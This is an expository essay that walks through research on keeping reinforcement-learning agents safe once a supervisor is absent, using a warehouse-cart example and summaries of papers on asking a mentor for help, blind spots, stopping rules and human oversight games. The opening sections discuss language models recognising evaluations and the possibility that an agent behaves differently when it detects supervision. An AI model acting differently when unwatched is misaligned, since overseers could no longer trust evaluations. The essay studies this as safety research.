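Language models get much more information about their situation than the cart does. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often recognise that they are being evaluated. The benchmark uses transcripts from current safety evaluations and real deployment to measure how reliably a model distinguishes the two and how easy each evaluation is to detect. The second measurement can show developers which tests to make more realistic.

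Another method is to check what a model writes for signs that it knows it is being tested. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count even a hedged remark that a situation might be a test, as well as comments about being in a sandbox or a simulated environment. This method detects only awareness that the model puts into words, so a low score doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the test.

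Neither measurement shows whether a model would break a learned constraint once its supervisor had left. A model may recognise a test and still behave the same way. Being tested also differs from being supervised, since some tests have nobody who can block an action and some deployed systems have a monitor that can. The models in these studies did not learn their constraints from a person's interventions.

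However, inferring unsupervised failures from supervised rescues is less reliable if the agent can recognise a test. The inference assumes that the agent behaves the same way up to the first rescue whether or not it is supervised, and an agent that can detect supervision may not. A more direct test would place the agent in pairs of situations that differ only in the visible signs of supervision, with a hidden supervisor ready to intervene in both, and compare how often it attempts a constrained action. This would work only if the agent could not detect the hidden supervisor.

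## Situations that training never showed

Premise 5 is that deployment presents the kinds of situation that training covered. Two warehouses that differ only in what is behind the back door illustrate what happens when this premise fails. In the occupied warehouse, people work behind the door, and the supervisor would forbid the last step through it. In the empty warehouse, the door opens onto an unused yard, and the supervisor would permit that step. The cart never goes near the door in training, so the interventions, the rewards and the cart's observations are the same in both warehouses.

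A learning method turns training data into a policy, so the cart ends up with the same policy in both warehouses. Let $x$ be the probability that this policy takes the back door, and suppose the cart otherwise takes the aisle. In the occupied warehouse, it violates the constraint with probability $x$. In the empty one, the best permitted return is 7 and the aisle gives 6, so the cart loses $1-x$ on average. Therefore

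$$P(\text{violation if occupied}) + \text{loss of return if empty} = x + (1-x) = 1.$$

As long as the cart stays away from the door, longer training or a better algorithm won't change this sum. Under a hard constraint, $x$ must be zero, and the cart gives up a return of 1 in the empty warehouse. This loss is modest only because the aisle exists. If every route to the goal were unfamiliar, the cart would have to give up the task.

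*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot tell which is which, and it has no aisle to fall back on.

### What a question is worth

The cart can escape the dilemma if it can ask someone. Suppose the door is permitted with probability $p$, a question costs $k$ units of return, and the answer is always correct. If the cart asks at the depot, it takes the back door after a yes and the aisle after a no, for an expected return of

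$$7p + 6(1-p) - k = 6 + p - k.$$

The cart gets 6 without asking, so it should ask when the penalty for asking, $k$, is less than $p$. If each of the three steps on the route independently has the 10% prior used earlier, $p$ is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. The cart should then accept a penalty of up to 0.73 for an answer. If it remembers the answer for 100 runs, it could accept up to 73, provided nothing changes behind the door.

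The value of asking depends on where the cart asks. If it drives up to the door first and is told no, it has to go back two steps and then take the aisle, for a return of only 2. Asking at the door is worthwhile only if $k < 5p - 4$, so when $p$ is 73%, it isn't worthwhile even if asking carries no penalty ($k = 0$).

Wrong answers are a bigger problem than the penalty for asking. Suppose harm again counts as a loss of 1,000 units of return, and the supervisor wrongly approves 1% of forbidden doors. These mistakes lose 2.7 units per question on average, while correct answers gain only 0.73. Asking is better than taking the aisle only if the supervisor wrongly approves fewer than about 0.27% of forbidden doors.

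### Assumptions that tell the warehouses apart

A cart that can't ask needs some assumption that connects the back door to what it saw in training.

| Assumption | How it settles the back door | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | The cart detects people behind the door, and people were the reason for earlier interventions | The danger is a stairwell, and nobody is there |
| Known dynamics | A map shows that the door opens onto the crossing, which the supervisor has already forbidden | The map is out of date |
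| Similarity between states | The supervisor let the cart through an almost identical door | A small difference between the doors matters a lot |

A map of the dynamics shows where the door leads, but the cart also needs a label for that place or for something like it. The training data can't confirm any of these assumptions at the door, because both warehouses produced the same data. The developer has to justify them from other knowledge, such as a floor plan or an inspection of the yard. For the same reason, the three rules for unlabelled pairs could fit every label and still give different answers about the door.

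Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious way to avoid it, which is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By this standard, an agent that has entered Hell does perfectly from then on, since no action there is better than any other. A hard constraint rules out this standard because past violations still count.

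### Blind spots

The cart has no data about the back door, and could in principle detect that. A new situation that looks like an old one is harder to handle. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car can't tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it drives on instead of pulling over.

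In the blind-spot model, the agent's observations leave out some features of the real world, so several real states can produce the same observation. An observation is a blind spot if the agent's learned action would be unacceptable in at least one of those states. More simulator training can't help, because the agent can't distinguish states that call for different actions. Testing for unfamiliar observations doesn't help either, because the agent has seen the observation many times and may be confident about it.

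A single objection from an overseer is enough to prove that an observation is a blind spot, but no number of approvals can rule one out. For example, if 2% of the big white vehicles on the road are ambulances, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 include none.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a classifier to predict where the agent's blind spots are, so that it can ask for help there. An overseer first labels the agent's actions in the real environment, either by correcting them or by demonstrating the task. The Dawid-Skene algorithm then combines the conflicting labels for each observation and estimates how common blind spots are and how often they receive an "acceptable" label. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, extends the predictions to observations without labels. The method works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe,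 such as the size and colour of a vehicle.

They tested the method on two games with a simulated overseer. In their version of Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes, and flying high before a copper pipe carries a penalty of 100. The agent can't tell copper from steel. The table shows the results with a lenient overseer, who objects only to seriously bad actions.

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of steps with a question |
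|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, with every disagreement counted as an error | −186.5 | 23% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, with the overseer checking each disagreement | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent recovered 58% of the reward lost by never asking, and it needed help on only 14% of steps. That is useful, but a reward of −125 presumably means the bird still incurred the large penalty in a typical run. With the checked demonstrations, the agent did worse than it did by never asking. The demonstrations covered low starting positions where its actions were still acceptable, so it didn't ask for help there and went on to fly high.

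In the other game, Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch good fruit and should avoid bad fruit that looks the same to it. The overseer's corrections steered the agent away before it got close to bad fruit, so an agent that later started close to one had no labels for that situation. The researchers learned a model of the game's dynamics and used it to extend each objection to the states the agent would have reached next. The agent then did about as well as one that had collected its labels by running into the danger.

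More accurate labels did not always make the agent safer. When the simulated demonstrator in Catcher took acceptable but not optimal actions, the accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48% to 93%, yet the reward in deployment fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The method had underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent asked for help on 15% of steps instead of 29%. The classifier also gave equal weight to missed blind spots and needless questions. If an error is 100 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1%.

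### Asking a mentor after training

The supervisor could remain available to answer questions after training without watching the agent. Selective querying during training already requires the agent to decide when to ask a person, but in deployment, failing to ask may cause a real accident.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), the agent can delegate single actions to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still attainable, and that it takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some small $\epsilon$. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and what the advisor would do in it. At regular intervals it draws one with probability proportional to its credibility and looks for the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true.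 It takes such an action itself only if a sane advisor might take it under every hypothesis that is still credible. Otherwise it delegates and learns from what the advisor does.

If the hypotheses are the two warehouses, the cart won't use the back door on its own at first. If the advisor goes through the door once, that shows it is permitted. If the advisor would use a permitted door on at least 10% of trips, the chance that the advisor takes other routes on all of 30 trips in the empty warehouse is at most 4%.

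Kosoy proves that the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, so halving this bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. The proof also limits the expected number of delegations, apart from some unlikely cases. With two hypotheses, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, the limit is about 180 delegations over a horizon of roughly 10,000 steps. The proof allows traps with no way out, because it discards only states that the agent can't reach from the start. This answers a reader's objection in the comments that the result seems to apply only where the agent can get from any state to any other. A more serious limitation is that the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, which Kosoy herself calls unrealistic for humans.

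A finite list of hypotheses is also a lot to assume for a machine with a camera. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity between states instead. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at this step, and let $\pi^m$ be the policy of the mentor who answers the questions. They assume that

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

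for any two states $s$ and $s'$. With $L = 0.2$, copying what the mentor did in a state 0.1 away raises the risk by at most 2 percentage points. Blind spots break this assumption if the distance uses only what the agent can observe. The ambulance and the white car are then at distance zero, but the right action for one may be disastrous for the other.

Similarity alone still isn't enough. If the agent asks questions less and less often, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides a line of states into many sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action is only slightly risky, but the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its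 chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary online learning. It keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and tests them by asking the mentor what to do at random steps. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor chose that action. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, and so does the amount by which its risk of ever causing a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's.

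They do so slowly, though. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the bound on the extra risk shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a state.

| Features | Questions in a million steps | Extra risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

An agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but the theorem gives little reason to expect this soon for a machine with a camera. Its bounds on the number of questions are upper bounds, though, so a real system might need far fewer.

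The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophes to earning reward when some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again asks questions less and less often. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor because it also works out which of the advisor's possible actions is best, but it needs the finite list of hypotheses to do so.

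### Handing back control

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by having it start out believing that rewards can be as low as $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long series of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose the aisle is worth 0.6 to the cart, and the back door is worth 0.7 if permitted and −1,000 if forbidden. The cart then takes the door only if it puts the chance that the door is forbidden below 0.01%.

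If even the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the value recovers. The mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' scheme had to recognise every catastrophic one.

The mentor also takes over at random times, because the agent might otherwise never discover that a new route is good. In the schedule used for the proof, a takeover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The mentor's share of the time eventually goes to zero, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is still about 70% around step one million and 26% around step one billion. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps.

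The safety result covers events that a short computer program can recognise from the agent's history. No such event happens under the agent's control before it has happened under a mentor's. The first trip through the back door is one of these events, so a mentor would have to make it. But suppose a mentor has driven through on a quiet night, when the yard was empty. A daytime trip is still a new event, but the guarantee weakens as the description needed to separate dangerous trips from safe ones gets longer. The agent is also an idealisation, because its beliefs start from a universal prior that no computer can calculate exactly.

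### Stopping when the data run out

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study an agent that can stop but can't ask for help. The agent learns from an expert's states and actions in the training environment, and from recordings of the same expert in the new environment. Like public dashcam footage, these recordings show the states but not the actions. As with the two warehouses, if the expert meets entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited training data can't determine the right actions in the new one.

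The learner chooses one policy that fits all the training data, and a small set of other policies that also fit it, called "validators". The agent follows its policy only while every validator would take the same action. For example, if builders add a junction to the aisle, policies that all learned to drive down the old aisle may disagree about which way to turn, in which case the cart stops at the junction.

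The validators have to disagree with the agent's policy no later than the expert would, but the learner doesn't know the expert's policy in the new environment. Suppose the learner draws $K$ validators at random from the same distribution as some rival policy. By symmetry, the probability that the rival disagrees before all the validators is at most $1/(K+1)$. A game-theoretic argument extends this bound to every rival, including the expert. About 100 validators therefore keep the failure rate on the recorded runs near 1%, however long the runs are.

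The number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, divided by the square of the permitted error. For a million candidates and an error of 5%, this is roughly 5,500 runs of each kind if the total cost of a run is at most 1, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. Collecting that many runs may be feasible with dashcam footage, but it requires an expert who has already worked in the new environment.

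The theorem guarantees that the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new environment it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. An agent that stopped at the first step of every run in the new environment could meet both conditions. The calculation also ignores costs after the stop. Ignoring them is reasonable for a cart that stops at a junction but not for a car that stops in the fast lane, and on the ramp the cart can't stop at all.

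### When the human also has to choose

An agent's question helps only if someone pays attention to it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the human's attention as well as the agent's behavior. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent doesn't ask, the human can't intervene, which is meant to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

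Overman and Bayati's main result is that, under two assumptions, the human doesn't lose if the agent gains by acting alone in some state instead of asking. The first assumption is that the two are playing a Markov potential game, in which a change in either player's policy changes that player's value and a shared function by the same amount. The second is that extra questions don't in themselves benefit the human. In the main experiments, both players have the same reward, so the result holds by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight alone without making the pair unsafe.

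Safety may still reduce task performance. If each correction reduces task value by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reductions of 0.1 per correction could add up to a loss of 10.

In a grid-world experiment, the researchers trained a policy to reach a goal and then put lava on its route. The two players share a reward that subtracts 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Asking and overseeing together subtract 0.2, so they are worthwhile if they have more than a 0.4% chance of preventing a violation. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players ended up intervening on 28% of steps. The lava was new to the original policy, but the two players learned when to ask and oversee on the map that contained it, so the experiment doesn't show that they would recognise a hazard that neither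 had met.

A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers converted 144 scenarios about software tools into small decision problems, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without knowing which guests the user meant. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, played the agent and the human. The researchers trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

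| Type of step | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

This coordination is impressive, but if the two players' lapses are independent, about 0.8% of risky steps still lack oversight. With two or three risky steps per task, that affects about 2% of tasks. The test scenarios were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the training scenarios and had the same structure. A language model played the human, so the experiment provides no evidence about how attentive a person would be.

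### The case for a clean break

Even with these designs, people might remove the supervisor completely because some tasks are too fast for questions. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to take over. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also expect human feedback to arrive late in real applications.

Even rare questions can keep several people busy. If 100 carts each take ten steps a second and ask a question on 1% of those steps, they produce ten questions a second. At the 0.8 seconds per judgement measured in Pong, answering them would take eight people working without a break.

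People may also stop reading the questions carefully. Overman and Bayati name unwarranted trust as one way humans lose control of a system that isn't trying to escape. A mentor who rightly approves 99 requests in a row will probably examine the next one less closely, but the cart in the earlier example could tolerate wrong approvals for only about 0.27% of forbidden doors. A mentor's help can also hide weaknesses, as when the supervisor always pushed the cart across the crossing. A developer who knows that no mentor will be available has to look for those weaknesses before deployment.

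A good compromise is for the cart to ask at the depot and treat silence as a no. If nobody answers in time, it takes the aisle, so a missing mentor reduces its return but not its safety. A mentor who wrongly says yes can still cause harm. This works only if the cart already knows that the aisle is a safe default, and a car in the middle of overtaking may have no such default. The compromise also doesn't help with blind spots, because the cart won't ask about a situation it mistakes for a familiar one.
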